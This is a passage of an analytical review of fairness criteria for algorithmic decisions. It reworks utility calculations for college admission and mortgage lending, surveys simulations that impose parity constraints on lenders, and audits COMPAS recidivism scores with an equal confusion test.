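Hertweck and Räz call I(S; Y) "legacy". I(S; Ŷ | Y) measures the violation of equalized odds and is the only part that the classifier affects. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 60% and 40%, I(S; Y) is about 0.03 bits, and equalized odds reduces the sum of the two terms to that figure. Only classifiers that satisfy equalized odds minimize this sum, whereas several kinds of classifier minimize the total variation distance.

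*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* examines how much utility is lost when the violation is reduced. "Utility" there means I(Ŷ; Y), the information that the prediction carries about the outcome, not the value of a result to a person. For each permitted level of violation, the paper considers the most informative predictor possible. It proves that if the predictor can use a randomly selected model and reveal which one was used, each further equal reduction in the violation loses at least as much information as the previous one.

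A further theorem assumes that the features reveal nothing about a person's group beyond what the outcome already reveals, and that no outcome is exclusive to certain groups. Under these assumptions, any predictor more informative than the best one that ignores the group violates equalized odds. The assumption about features is strong, since a browsing history, for instance, may reveal a person's sex quite accurately whatever the outcome. In the paper's experiments on census income data, though, the model that ignored sensitive attributes had a violation close to zero, and the model that used them gained information only by increasing the violation.

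The results also differed greatly between datasets. On census income and COMPAS data, the violation could be reduced almost to zero with a low and steady loss of information. On a bank's marketing data, the loss was small at first but rose steeply as the violation approached zero, so allowing a very small violation recovered nearly all the lost information.

Falling slightly short of equalized odds loosens the bound on group utility only a little. If true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most two percentage points, the total variation distance exceeds the base-rate gap by at most 0.02. With a range of 140, that adds at most 2.8 units to the worst case. On data like the bank's, exact equality doesn't seem worth requiring for such a small improvement.

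*Classification* describes an analysis of credit scores for about 174,000 Americans, in which a default again costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. A single cut-off for everyone was more profitable than equalized odds, which was more profitable than demographic parity.

### Changing the outcomes

Better predictions and different cut-offs do not change base rates, but a college or a lender may be able to change them by improving people's outcomes. A college can offer tutoring or financial help, for example, so that more students complete their degrees. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the protected group's failure rate has to fall, because in their simplest admissions example the group remains at a disadvantage even when all its members are admitted.

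For the lender that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, repayers' average utility is 88 units higher than defaulters', so each percentage point added to the protected group's base rate raises that group's average utility by 0.88 units. Raising the base rate from 40% to 50% halves the utility gap between the groups, from 17.6 to 8.8 units. At 60%, joint independence holds. This assumes that the lender recognizes the new repayers as reliably as the old ones, which may not be true if its model learned from earlier records.

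If all rejections have the same value, supporting the people selected can be enough to equalize average utility. The demographic parity lender approves half of each group, but 5% of the comparison group and 20% of the protected group are approved and then default. Suppose better terms or advice enabled three quarters of those defaulters in the protected group to repay. Approved repayers would then make up 45% of each group and approved defaulters 5%. The base rates would still differ, at 60% and 55%, but both groups would average 43 units. The protected group would gain 21 units and the comparison group would lose nothing, whereas the coin toss equalized utility only by making the comparison group worse off.

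## Calculations for college admission and mortgages

Fadina and Schmidt illustrate their theory with two calculations in monetary terms, one about college admission and one about mortgages. They took a few inputs from a study of American earnings and chose the rest themselves. Like the earlier lending examples, these calculations can show that equal selection rates don't guarantee equal utility. They can also test a proposed remedy, and the one proposed for mortgages widens the gap in utility between groups. The calculations cannot show how large the gap is at any real college or bank.

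### A college with equal admission rates

In the simplest case, a completed degree is worth 170,000 to the student, while dropouts and rejected applicants gain nothing. The college admits 80% of each group. Among admitted students, 90% of the comparison group and 70% of the protected group graduate.

| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, graduates | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 |
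| Admitted, drops out | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group utility | 0.72 × 170,000 = 122,400 | 0.56 × 170,000 = 95,200 |

The disadvantage is 27,200 per applicant, even though demographic parity holds. Each percentage point of difference in graduation rates adds 0.80 × 1,700 = 1,360 to it.

To close the gap through admissions alone, the college would need 72% of the protected group to graduate. At a 70% graduation rate, it would have to admit 0.72 ÷ 0.70, or about 102.9%, of the group. Even admitting the whole group leaves a gap of 170,000 × (0.72 − 0.70) = 3,400. The earlier version, *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*, put this gap at about 500, which does not follow from its own inputs.

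A limit on places changes the answer. Suppose 1,250 people apply for 1,000 places, and 250 of them belong to the protected group. If the college admits a share x of the protected group, it has 1,000 − 250x places left for the other 1,000 applicants, so it admits a share 1 − 0.25x of them. The groups have equal utility when

0.7x = 0.9 × (1 − 0.25x),

which gives x = 0.9 ÷ 0.925, or about 97.3%. The college then admits about 243 protected applicants and 757 others, and both groups average about 115,800.

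Fadina and Schmidt write that fixing the number of places "improves the situation a bit". Fixing the number makes equality possible only because every extra place for the protected group then comes from the comparison group. Protected applicants gain about 20,600 on average, and comparison applicants lose about 6,600. The number of graduates falls from 860 to about 851 because 43 places go to people who are less likely to finish.

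The results are worse for the protected group if dropping out leaves a student in debt. Fadina and Schmidt set the value of an uncompleted degree at −60,000. The average value for an admitted student is then 0.9 × 170,000 − 0.1 × 60,000 = 147,000 in the comparison group and 0.7 × 170,000 − 0.3 × 60,000 = 101,000 in the protected group.

| Admission policy | Gap without debt | Gap with debt |
|---|---|---|
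| 80% of each group | 27,200 | 36,800 |
| 80% of the comparison group, all of the protected group | 3,400 | 16,600 |
| 1,000 places, all of the protected group and 75% of the others | −4,250 | 9,250 |

With debt included, no allocation of the 1,000 places closes the gap. The figure of 36,800 also equals the total variation bound, which is the total variation distance between the groups' shares of graduates, dropouts and rejected applicants (0.16) multiplied by the range of the values (230,000).

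Higher completion rates, the remedy Fadina and Schmidt favour, can equalise the two groups' utility in every version of the calculation. At equal admission rates, the protected group's graduation rate has to rise from 70% to 90%. If the college admits the whole group, a rate of 72% is enough when the calculation leaves out debt, and about 77% when it includes debt. The comparison group loses nothing in either case.

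### Where the college figures come from

*The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* obtains the 170,000 by subtracting expected lifetime earnings of about 1,420,000 for high school graduates from about 1,590,000 for people with "some college". Both figures are for people of median ability when college is expensive, and come from a study by the economist Douglas Webber. A discussion-paper version of that study, *Are College Costs Worth It?* (Webber, 2015), defines the category as "some college but no four-year degree", which includes both dropouts and people with two-year degrees. The 170,000 is therefore a poor measure of what a bachelor's degree is worth, and is hard to reconcile with the assumption that dropouts gain nothing.

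The Social Security Administration's *Education and Lifetime Earnings* directly compares bachelor's degrees with high school diplomas and estimates that a degree adds $655,000 to men's median lifetime earnings and $450,000 to women's. Discounted at 4% a year to age 20, the gains are $260,000 and $180,000. In the simplest case, the utility gap is always 16% of the value of a degree, so these figures would put it between $28,800 and $104,800. The impossible admission rate of 102.9% stays the same because the value of a degree cancels out when calculating it.

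The later version of the paper calls the debt of 60,000 an illustrative high-debt scenario. Webber gives the average student debt of a recent graduating class as $29,400. If dropouts owed that amount instead, the gap at equal admission rates would be about 31,900.

Fadina and Schmidt assumed an admission rate of 80% and graduation rates of 90% and 70%. American completion rates are much lower. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Yearly Progress and Completion* (2025) reports that 61.1% of students who started in the fall of 2019 completed a certificate or degree within six years. JBHE's *An Update on the Racial Gap in Six-Year College Completion Rates* (2025) uses the same data and gives rates of 69.0% for White students and 44.0% for Black students.

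Using these rates in the simplest case raises the gap from 27,200 to 34,000, and the gap that would remain after admitting the whole protected group rises from 3,400 to 19,040. This is only a rough check because the national rates cover part-time students and two-year colleges, while Fadina and Schmidt compare people of similar ability. Six years is also too short for some students to finish, and JBHE reports that 14.3% of the Black students were still enrolled at that point.

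The calculation also implicitly assumes that the protected group's graduation rate stays at 70% however many of its members the college admits. For the rate to stay at 70% even if the college admitted all of them, the 20% it now rejects would have to graduate as often as those it accepts. The algorithm's predictions for the protected group would then not help identify who will graduate, yet *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* assumes that the algorithm can partly predict this.

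The economists Lee, Shin and Lee also provide evidence against a constant graduation rate, finding that students whom a subsidy would draw into college are far more likely to drop out. If only 40% of the additional students graduated, 64% of the protected group would graduate under full admission, and the gap would be 13,600 instead of 3,400, or 30,400 with debt. Even then, the additional students would gain on average, because with these values, admission helps anyone whose chance of graduating is above 60,000 ÷ 230,000, or about 26%. So the case for raising completion rates is, if anything, stronger than the original calculation suggests.

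### The mortgage example

In the mortgage example, a house costs 300,000. The buyer has savings of 90,000 and needs to borrow 210,000 for ten years. Fadina and Schmidt work in the reduced setting and build its three values as follows:

| Result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | House now worth 400,000, minus savings of 90,000 | 310,000 |
| Approved, defaults | House sold for 250,000, minus savings of 90,000 | 160,000 |
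| Rejected | Earnings of 200,000, plus savings of 90,000, minus rent of 100,000 | 190,000 |

The sale price after a default is the average of a good case (300,000) and a bad one (200,000). The yearly rent is roughly 3% of the house price. The bank approves 80% of each group, and 95% of approved applicants repay in the comparison group and 90% in the protected group. These are all round numbers for illustration.

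Approved repayers therefore make up 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the comparison group and 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the protected group. The reduced formula gives

UD = 150,000 × (0.76 − 0.72) − 30,000 × (0.80 − 0.80) = 6,000.

The 150,000 is the difference between repaying and defaulting, and the −30,000 is the difference between defaulting and being turned down. The groups average 280,000 and 274,000.

### Why approving fewer applicants widens the gap

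Fadina and Schmidt then look for an approval rate p that would bring the protected group up to the comparison group's utility. They conclude that the bank should cut its approvals in the protected group from 80% to 60%, and call it surprising that a lower rate would help. Their equation is

−30,000 × (0.8 − p) = −60,000.

The right-hand side contains a misprint, since p = 0.6 requires −6,000. With −60,000 the solution would be an approval rate of −120%.

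Correcting the misprint does not rescue the conclusion. The equation changes the protected group's approval rate but leaves its share of approved repayers at 72%. If the bank approves only 60% of a group, at most 60% of the group can be approved and repay. With 90% of approved applicants repaying, the share is 0.9p, and the gap becomes

UD = 150,000 × (0.76 − 0.9p) − 30,000 × (0.8 − p) = 90,000 − 105,000p.

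The gap shrinks as p rises and reaches zero at p = 90 ÷ 105, or about 85.7%, so the bank has to approve more of the protected group to close it. At p = 60%, the gap is 27,000, more than four times its original size.

A defender of the cut could reply that a bank would reject its riskiest applicants first, so the repayment rate among those it still approves would rise. This helps less than one might expect. Suppose the bank could identify every future defaulter in the protected group and reject only them. Its approval rate would fall from 80% to 72%, everyone it approved would repay, and the gap would be

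150,000 × 0.04 − 30,000 × 0.08 = 3,600.

No cut in approvals can do better than that. To lower approvals to 60%, the bank would also have to reject applicants who would repay, amounting to 12% of the group, and the gap would grow to 18,000. Cutting approvals to 60% therefore at least triples the original gap, whichever applicants the bank rejects.

| Policy for the protected group | Approved repayers | Gap |
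|---|---|---|
| Approve 80%, of whom 90% repay | 72% | 6,000 |
| Approve 60%, of whom 90% repay | 54% | 27,000 |
| Approve 60%, all of whom repay | 60% | 18,000 |
| Approve 72%, all of whom repay | 72% | 3,600 |
| Approve 85.7%, of whom 90% repay | 77.1% | 0 |

The error appears in both versions of the paper. A bank that followed the advice would deny mortgages to a quarter of the protected applicants it now approves, even though the advice is meant to be fair to them.

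Real lenders may already approve a protected group at a lower rate. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) analyses more than 30 million American mortgage applications. Lenders denied about one in six in 2024, so 80% is a reasonable overall approval rate. Over 2018–2024, Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than White applicants, after controls for the lender and the applicant's finances. If the bank in the example approved 72.2% of the protected group instead of 80%, and 90% of those approved still repaid, the gap would be about 14,200.

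### When a refusal helps the applicant

Turning down an applicant with repayment probability r makes that person better off on average if

310,000r + 160,000 × (1 − r) < 190,000,

which means r below 20%. The protected group's approved applicants repay 90% of the time, so refusing a typical one is a serious loss. For refusal to help someone with a 90% chance of repaying, a default would have to be worth less than −890,000, on a house that cost 300,000. Lending too freely does harm borrowers in some simulations, but these values are nowhere near that point.

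The 20% threshold also lets the bank approve people it now rejects. If it approved the whole protected group, the gap would close as long as 40% of the newly approved applicants repaid. The proposed rate of 85.7% depends on the stronger assumption that 90% of the additional borrowers repay.

Even the 20% threshold depends on an inconsistency in the values. Fadina and Schmidt subtract the initial savings of 90,000 from the wealth of approved applicants, which gives their gain over the ten years. For rejected applicants they add the savings, which gives final wealth. Treating everyone alike changes the comparison:

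| | Repays | Defaults | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the paper | 310,000 | 160,000 | 190,000 |
| Gain over ten years | 310,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 |
| Final wealth | 400,000 | 250,000 | 190,000 |

On either consistent basis, a borrower who defaults ends up 60,000 better off than a rejected applicant, so refusing a loan never helps an applicant. Cutting approvals to 60% would widen the gap to 45,000, and closing it would require an approval rate of about 83.1%. The original gap is still 6,000 on either basis, because the value of a rejection cancels out when approval rates are equal.

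Defaulting leaves people better off than renting in this example because Fadina and Schmidt assume that even defaulters earn roughly enough over the ten years to cover the 210,000 they borrowed. A realistic default, with lost income and little left after the sale, could easily be worse than a rejection, but the example doesn't include one.

Fadina and Schmidt's more detailed model has a similar problem. In it, a borrower's future wealth, excluding the house, is normally distributed with a mean of 220,000 and a standard deviation of 30,000. The borrower defaults if this wealth is below the 200,000 owed, and then has to sell a house worth 400,000 for 320,000. The chance of default is about 25%. They report 256,000 for repayment and 54,000 for default, and infer that default can cause a severe loss.

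But both figures are already multiplied by the probability of the result. Dividing 54,000 by the chance of default gives an average of about 212,000 for a borrower who defaults. In the same model, people with equally low future wealth would average about 172,000 if the bank had rejected them, even with their savings added back. Default is much worse than repayment here, but it is still 40,000 better than having no loan.

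Fadina and Schmidt also recommend measures that soften the consequences of default, and this advice still holds after the corrections. With equal approval rates, the gap in the simpler example is 4% of the difference in value between repaying and defaulting. If defaulting borrowers could sell the house for 300,000 instead of 250,000, perhaps because they had more time to find a buyer, the gap would fall from 6,000 to 4,000, because the protected group would gain 4,000 per applicant and the comparison group 2,000.

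## Experiments that impose parity and measure what groups gain

A lender can meet a parity condition, which requires certain rates to match across groups, either by approving more people in one group or by approving fewer in the other. Several studies have imposed such a condition on a profit-maximizing lender and calculated what happens to each group, nearly all of them using assumed utilities rather than measured ones.

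### Credit scores after a loan

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether parity conditions improve a group's position over time, for example its average credit score. A repaid loan raises a borrower's score and a default lowers it, so the change in score works like a utility table. Liu and colleagues found that common parity conditions do not in general improve a group's position, and can harm it where an unconstrained lender would not.

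An invented group shows how this happens. Suppose its members' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a repaid loan adds 50 points to a score, and a default removes 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80%, so by its own choice it approves the top 20%. If demographic parity forces it to approve more, it works its way down the list:

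| Share of the group approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (no constraint) | +7.0 |
| 33% | +8.3 |
| 50% | +6.3 |
| 80% | −8.0 |

Parity leaves this group better off than the lender's own policy does if the required rate is below about 47%. Between 47% and 67%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than under the lender's own policy, and above 67% it falls.

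The study applied its model to credit data with real repayment records, but the model generated the later changes in score. *Delayed impact of fair machine learning* (2018), a blog summary of the study, describes a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, in which a person counted as a defaulter after leaving a debt unpaid for at least 90 days.

The summary also describes an alternative to parity, in which the lender picks the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score while keeping its own loss below a set limit. In the invented group, that rate is 33%, if the lender can afford it.

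Liu, Dean and colleagues also found that a natural form of measurement error makes parity conditions more likely to help. For instance, if a lender underestimates a group's chances of repaying, it initially approves too few of the group's members, so a constraint can raise the approval rate by more before it harms the group.

Later work accounts for delayed effects during training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a classifier with an unfair long-term effect below a user-set limit. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods first learn from past records, then estimate a candidate classifier's later effects by reweighting data on what happened to people. They therefore need records of those later effects, which a table of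 repayments and defaults does not contain.

### How a bank meets the constraint

Parity can also harm a group immediately. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) studies a regulator that assumes a utility for each result and requires a bank to give two groups the same average utility. The bank then chooses the most profitable policy that complies. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are special cases of this requirement. For equal opportunity, the regulator counts only loans to people who repay and scales their value by the group's base rate.

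In the main example, each group contains three equally common types of applicant. The types' chances of repaying are 75%, 75% and 25% in the comparison group, and 100%, 0% and 0% in the protected group. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds.

Without a constraint, the bank approves six sevenths of the comparison group's repayers and all of the protected group's. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match. To raise the comparison group's rate, the bank would have to lend to people with a 25% chance of repaying, which costs more than it is worth, so it instead turns away one in seven of the protected group's repayers. Every loan in this example is worth 1 to its recipient, so the protected group's utility falls from 1/3 to 2/7, while the comparison group's stays at 2/3.

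The example gives enough detail to work out the bank's best response to other constraints, and the results under the running table, where a repaid loan is worth 100 units, a default −40 and a rejection 0:

| Constraint | Approved (S = 0, S = 1) | Comparison group's utility | Protected group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7%, 33.3% | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| Equal opportunity | 66.7%, 28.6% | 43.3 | 28.6 |
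| Demographic parity | 33.3%, 33.3% | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Equal utility | 51.3%, 33.3% | 33.3 | 33.3 |

None of the constraints in this experiment helps the protected group. Demographic parity halves the comparison group's approvals and reverses the utility gap. Requiring equal utility closes the gap by lowering the comparison group's utility by 10 units.

The constraints also don't bring the bank much closer to joint independence. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.42 without a constraint, under equal opportunity and under demographic parity, and 0.38 under equal utility. With base rates of 58% and 33%, it could be as low as 0.25.

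### When a constraint helps the right group

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a constraint never harms the disadvantaged group if the same group is disadvantaged under both the assumed and the true utilities. Equal opportunity failed in the example because it compares approval rates among repayers, and the protected group's rate was higher, at 100% to 86%.

The proof starts from the case where the regulator's utilities are correct. The bank's maximum profit from a group peaks at the average utility the group gets without a constraint, and declines as the bank has to provide more or less than that. If both groups must get the same utility, the bank's best choice lies between the two peaks, so the constraint never lowers the worse-off group's utility or raises the better-off group's. Anyone in the worse-off group who would have received a loan without the constraint still gets one, so the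 result also holds when the regulator estimates utilities imperfectly.

The utility estimates can be rough. If every assumed utility is within a factor of 1.2 of the true one, the constraint helps the right group whenever one group's assumed average utility is more than 1.44 times (1.2 squared) the other's.

These results assume that a loan never lowers an applicant's expected utility. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that dropping this assumption would not change the results, but this is wrong for the theorem about agreement. The earlier lender that knows exactly who will repay, with base rates of 60% and 40%, is a counterexample. The protected group is worse off both in approval rates and in the running table, but approving 60% of each group lowers the protected group's utility from 40 to 32 units. A bank that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default would choose that rate if the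 protected group were 10% of applicants. A regulator that takes harmful loans into account therefore needs to know more than which group is worse off.

### A gain for one group without a loss for the other

An earlier version, *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), includes an example in which parity works much better. Two groups are the same size, and half of each would repay a loan. The available information predicts repayment poorly in the protected group, where half the members have a 60% chance of repaying and half have a 40% chance. In the comparison group, the same information separates repayers from defaulters perfectly. The bank lends only to people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying, so it lends to the comparison group's repayers and to nobody in the protected group.

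The paper stops there, but the bank's best response to each constraint follows from the same figures. Utilities are again from the running table, and profit is per applicant:

| Constraint | Protected group's utility | Comparison group's utility | Bank's profit | Distance from joint independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Demographic parity | 22 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
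| Equal opportunity | 22 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Equal utility | 22 | 22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

All three constraints make the bank lend to the protected applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, and none makes it lend to those with a lower chance. The protected group gets 22 units of utility in each case. Compared with demographic parity, the other two constraints only lower the comparison group's utility and the bank's profit.

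The gaps match the formulas for each condition. Under demographic parity, the bank approves half of each group, with success rates of 100% and 60%, so the gap is 0.5 × 0.4 × 140 = 28 units. Under equal opportunity, the groups have equal shares of approved repayers, and the 8-unit gap comes from approved defaulters, who make up 20% of the protected group and none of the comparison group. Equal opportunity also comes closest to joint independence, but it leaves a gap that the equal-utility constraint removes.

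### Hiding the protected attribute

Some laws forbid decision makers from using a protected attribute. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that this can harm everyone. In their example, applicants with a certain feature in their application have a 67% chance of repaying if they belong to one group and a 33% chance if they belong to the other. For applicants without the feature, the chances are reversed. A bank that needs a chance above 60% can identify the better half of each group if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Without that information, it estimates a 50% chance for every applicant and lends to nobody.

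Joint independence holds whether or not the bank can see the attribute, since the two groups' confusion tables match each other in both situations. Under the running table, each group averages 26.7 units when the bank can see the attribute and zero when it cannot.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also cite the economists Doleac and Hansen, who found that "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from seeing applicants' criminal records, reduced minority applicants' chances of getting a job. The 2019 version adds that European insurers have had to ignore sex when setting premiums since December 2012, and that the difference between what men and women paid eventually grew. Unlike the simulations, these are observed effects on people, but both policies restrict what information decision-makers can use instead of equalizing a rate across groups.

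### Searching for policies with equal utility

Gupta and colleagues ran the most extensive of the recent experiments. They trained neural networks on real and synthetic data and then searched through decision rules based on the networks' scores. For each rule, they calculated the decision maker's utility and the gap in average utility between two groups. They assumed these values for the people affected:

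| Data | Selected, good outcome | Selected, bad outcome | Not selected, good outcome | Not selected, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (1,000 applications) and synthetic credit | 10 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Home Credit (98,859 applications) | 100 | −50 | −10 | 0 |
| Synthetic hiring | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Intensive care (4,559 patients with sepsis) | 100 | −40 | 100 | −20 |

On German Credit, where the groups were men and women, closing the utility gap completely left the lender with less than 75% of its maximum utility. The lender could keep about 98% when the aim was instead to maximize the worse-off group's utility. No policy with equal utilities can give the worse-off group more than that maximum. If the 98% figure was measured at the maximum, the lender's additional loss under exact equality does not benefit the worse-off group.

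They also compared these rules with ones chosen for the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity. In terms of utility, the accuracy and equal-opportunity rules covered only a small range of the possible trade-offs and were often worse than rules chosen directly for utility. This is expected from the gap formula for equal opportunity.

How much equality costs the lender depends heavily on how much it loses when a borrower defaults. The assumed loss is very small, at 1% of the loan in German Credit and 0.1% in Home Credit. On a one-year loan at 5% interest, a lender that loses 1% on a default breaks even on an applicant with a 17% chance of repaying. Under the assumed values, the applicant is better off with the loan only if that chance is above 31%, so the lender would profit from many loans that harm borrowers. A lender that stood to lose most of the principal would face quite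 different trade-offs.

The same assumption affects the paper's main recommendation, which is to make decisions near the cut-off partly at random. Gupta and colleagues measure the range of good trade-offs available on a scale from 0 to 1. With one rule for both sexes, randomization raised this figure on German Credit from 0.18 to 0.35 in the training data, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 in new data. With a separate rule for each sex, it raised the figure in new data from 0.63 to 0.96.

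However, when they varied the lender's gains and losses on the synthetic credit data, randomization brought no improvement if the lender earned no more on a repaid loan than it lost on a default. This condition holds for most ordinary lending, including the lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

The values for the intensive-care example, where doctors decide whether to put a patient on a ventilator, are even stranger. The calculation assumes that this decision doesn't affect the patient's chance of survival. A survivor gets 100 units either way, while a patient who dies gets −40 with a ventilator and −20 without one, so a ventilator never benefits a patient. The hospital can narrow a gap in utility between groups only by ventilating fewer dying patients in the worse-off group or more in the better-off group. A difference of one percentage point in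 survival changes a group's average utility by 1.2 units. To offset it, the hospital would have to ventilate additional dying patients equal to 6% of the better-off group. Nobody would recommend this, and the example shows how much the results depend on assuming that decisions don't change outcomes.

Gupta and colleagues report the size of the gap but not each group's confusion table. Their results therefore do not show how close any policy came to joint independence, or how much of the equality came from making the better-off group worse off.

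### Approving the least promising applicants

Wilms and Heitz describe one simulation in enough detail to answer the question about lowering. They created two synthetic groups and assumed that selection is worth 1 to a person who succeeds and −1 to one who fails, so it helps people whose chance of success is above 50%. The decision maker gains 1 from a success and loses 0.5 from a failure, so without a constraint it selects everyone whose chance of success is above 33%.

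They then looked for the most profitable way to reach each size of utility gap. To bring the gap down to about 0.18, the decision maker raises the cut-off to 42% in group 0 and selects everybody in group 1. Both changes narrow the gap. The higher cut-off helps group 0 because the people it excludes would have lost on average, while selecting everybody harms group 1 because the additional people all have less than a 33% chance of success.

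Below 0.18, the best policy selects people in group 1 who have a low chance of success and rejects those with the highest.

This happens because rejecting the people most likely to succeed has become the way to lower group 1's average with the least loss to the decision maker. When the decision maker rejects someone who is certain to succeed, the decision maker loses 1 and the group's total utility falls by 1. Rejecting someone with a 60% chance loses the decision maker 0.4 and lowers the total by 0.2, which is twice the loss for the same reduction. A decision maker told only to equalize utility would therefore deny the opportunity to the people who would benefit most. Philosophers call equality reached by making the better-off worse off "levelling down", and many object to it.

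The reversal depends on selection harming some people. When Wilms and Heitz assumed that selection benefits everyone equally, as is implicit in demographic parity, the best policies always selected the most promising members of each group.

The usual pattern also held in real census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was trained on 5,000 people and tested on 40,222. The most accurate rule used a cut-off of 50% for both groups. Reducing the difference in selection rates to 5 percentage points required lowering the cut-off for one group and raising it for the other. If selection is a benefit, part of the reduction came from taking it away from members of the group that had been selected more often.

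A competing algorithm that had no access to the protected attribute produced nearly the same pair of cut-offs, apparently by inferring group membership from other features. Removing the attribute from the data therefore does not ensure that both groups face the same standard, or that neither is levelled down.

### Equalizing prediction errors instead

Developers sometimes equalize a model's errors across groups and leave the decisions to someone else. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, tested whether this improves the final distribution of benefits. They studied the division of a limited budget, not classification, so the confusion table does not apply. They scored each division higher for larger benefits and for a more even spread across groups, and measured how far its score fell below the best possible score.

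In a simulation with moderately unequal groups, adding a penalty for unequal errors reduced the measure of error disparity from 0.228 to 0.142. The shortfall rose from 0.215 to 0.228, a difference well within the variation between runs.

They also used records of 48,784 patients, 11.4% of them Black, to divide a healthcare budget. They used each patient's number of chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs to estimate how much that patient would benefit from a unit of care. With a simple linear model, the error penalty reduced the shortfall from 0.193 to 0.179. When they also trained the model on the score of the resulting division, the shortfall fell to 0.131. With a larger neural network, the penalty made almost no difference (0.139 without it and 0.142 with it), while training on the score as well reduced the shortfall to 0.130. The score combines total benefit with equality, so these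 figures don't measure what each racial group gained.

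## Audits of systems in use and the parity measures applied to them

An audit of a working system starts from records, which usually give each person's group, prediction and outcome but not what the result was worth to them. An auditor can use these records to test joint independence and to calculate an upper limit on the utility gap between groups for any utility table with a given range.

### The equal confusion test

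Gursoy and Kakadiaris arrange the records in a table with one row for each group and one column for each cell of the confusion table. Under joint independence, every group would spread across the columns in the same proportions, apart from chance. The count to expect in each entry is

E = row total × column total ÷ n,

where n is the number of people. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts, O, and the expected ones, each divided by the expected count:

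χ² = Σ (O − E)² ÷ E.

With two groups and four cells, chance alone would push the statistic above 16.3 only once in a thousand audits.

A large sample makes the statistic large even when the groups barely differ, so Gursoy and Kakadiaris measure the size of the departure separately. They use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). For q groups and r cells,

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × the smaller of q − 1 and r − 1)).

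To find which entries differ from their expected counts, they calculate a residual for each one by dividing the difference between the observed and expected counts by the standard error of that difference. A residual beyond ±3.29 is significant at the 0.001 level. They recommend this strict level because a table with many entries is more likely to contain some large residuals by chance.

### Violent-recidivism scores in Broward County

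Gursoy and Kakadiaris applied the test to COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. They examined its scores for violent reoffending, using ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida, where courts consult the scores mainly before trial. Removing incomplete cases and people who had not spent at least two years out of custody left 4,020 of the 11,757 people scored before trial.

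The coding here is the reverse of the lender's. Outcome 1 means that prosecutors charged the person with a violent offence within two years, and prediction 1 means a medium or high risk score, which the audit treats as "risky". A true positive is therefore a reoffender whom COMPAS rated risky. Swapping the labels does not affect joint independence or the total variation distance.

The test gave p below 0.001 for both sex and race, with V at 0.12 for sex and 0.13 for race. Gursoy and Kakadiaris call both departures small but statistically significant. These are the counts for the two largest racial groups:

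| Result | African-American | Caucasian | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffends, rated risky | 250 (13.0%) | 64 (4.4%) | +8.6 points |
| Reoffends, rated low-risk | 154 (8.0%) | 110 (7.5%) | +0.5 |
| Does not reoffend, rated risky | 468 (24.4%) | 198 (13.6%) | +10.8 |
| Does not reoffend, rated low-risk | 1,046 (54.5%) | 1,087 (74.5%) | −20.0 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,459 | |

The total variation distance is about 0.20. The recorded base rates of reoffending are 21.1% and 11.9%, so any classifier would have a distance of at least about 0.09. The remaining 0.11 is the difference in false positives, which a different classifier could have reduced.

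Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 31% of African-Americans and 15% of Caucasians as risky. Gursoy and Kakadiaris's table shows that COMPAS correctly rated the other 69% of African-American non-reoffenders as low-risk, but their text says that 69% were wrongly rated risky.

The residuals for African-American defendants are 9.6, 1.0, 8.5 and −13.1, in the order of the table. Only the second, for false negatives, is insignificant, because false negatives make up about 8% of each group. The false negative rates differ, however, with COMPAS missing 38% of African-American reoffenders and 63% of Caucasian ones.

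The two values of V represent departures of different sizes, because the formula divides by three for the six racial groups and by one for the two sexes. Comparing only African-American and Caucasian defendants gives a V of 0.22. The total variation distance between men and women is 0.12, and their base rates account for 0.09 of it, so COMPAS itself adds far less to the difference between the sexes than to the difference between these racial groups. Calling the difference for race "small" also understates it, since a distance of 0.20 means that one in five members of a group would need a different result for the two distributions to match.

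The results also vary with the combination of sex and race. African-American men and Caucasian women differ by 0.30, while none of the four counts for African-American women differs significantly from its expected value.

The race test fails a rule that Gursoy and Kakadiaris cite, which requires expected counts of at least five in 80% of the entries and at least one in all of them. Their data include only 26 Asian and 7 Native American defendants, so 7 of the 24 expected counts are below five and two are below one. The conclusion still holds, because the two largest groups alone give a statistic of 168.

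A more serious objection is that no classifier could have passed the test. Comparing only the two groups' reoffending rates already gives a statistic of 49, and splitting each outcome by prediction can never lower it. The evidence against COMPAS in particular is therefore its excess of false positives, not its failure of the test.

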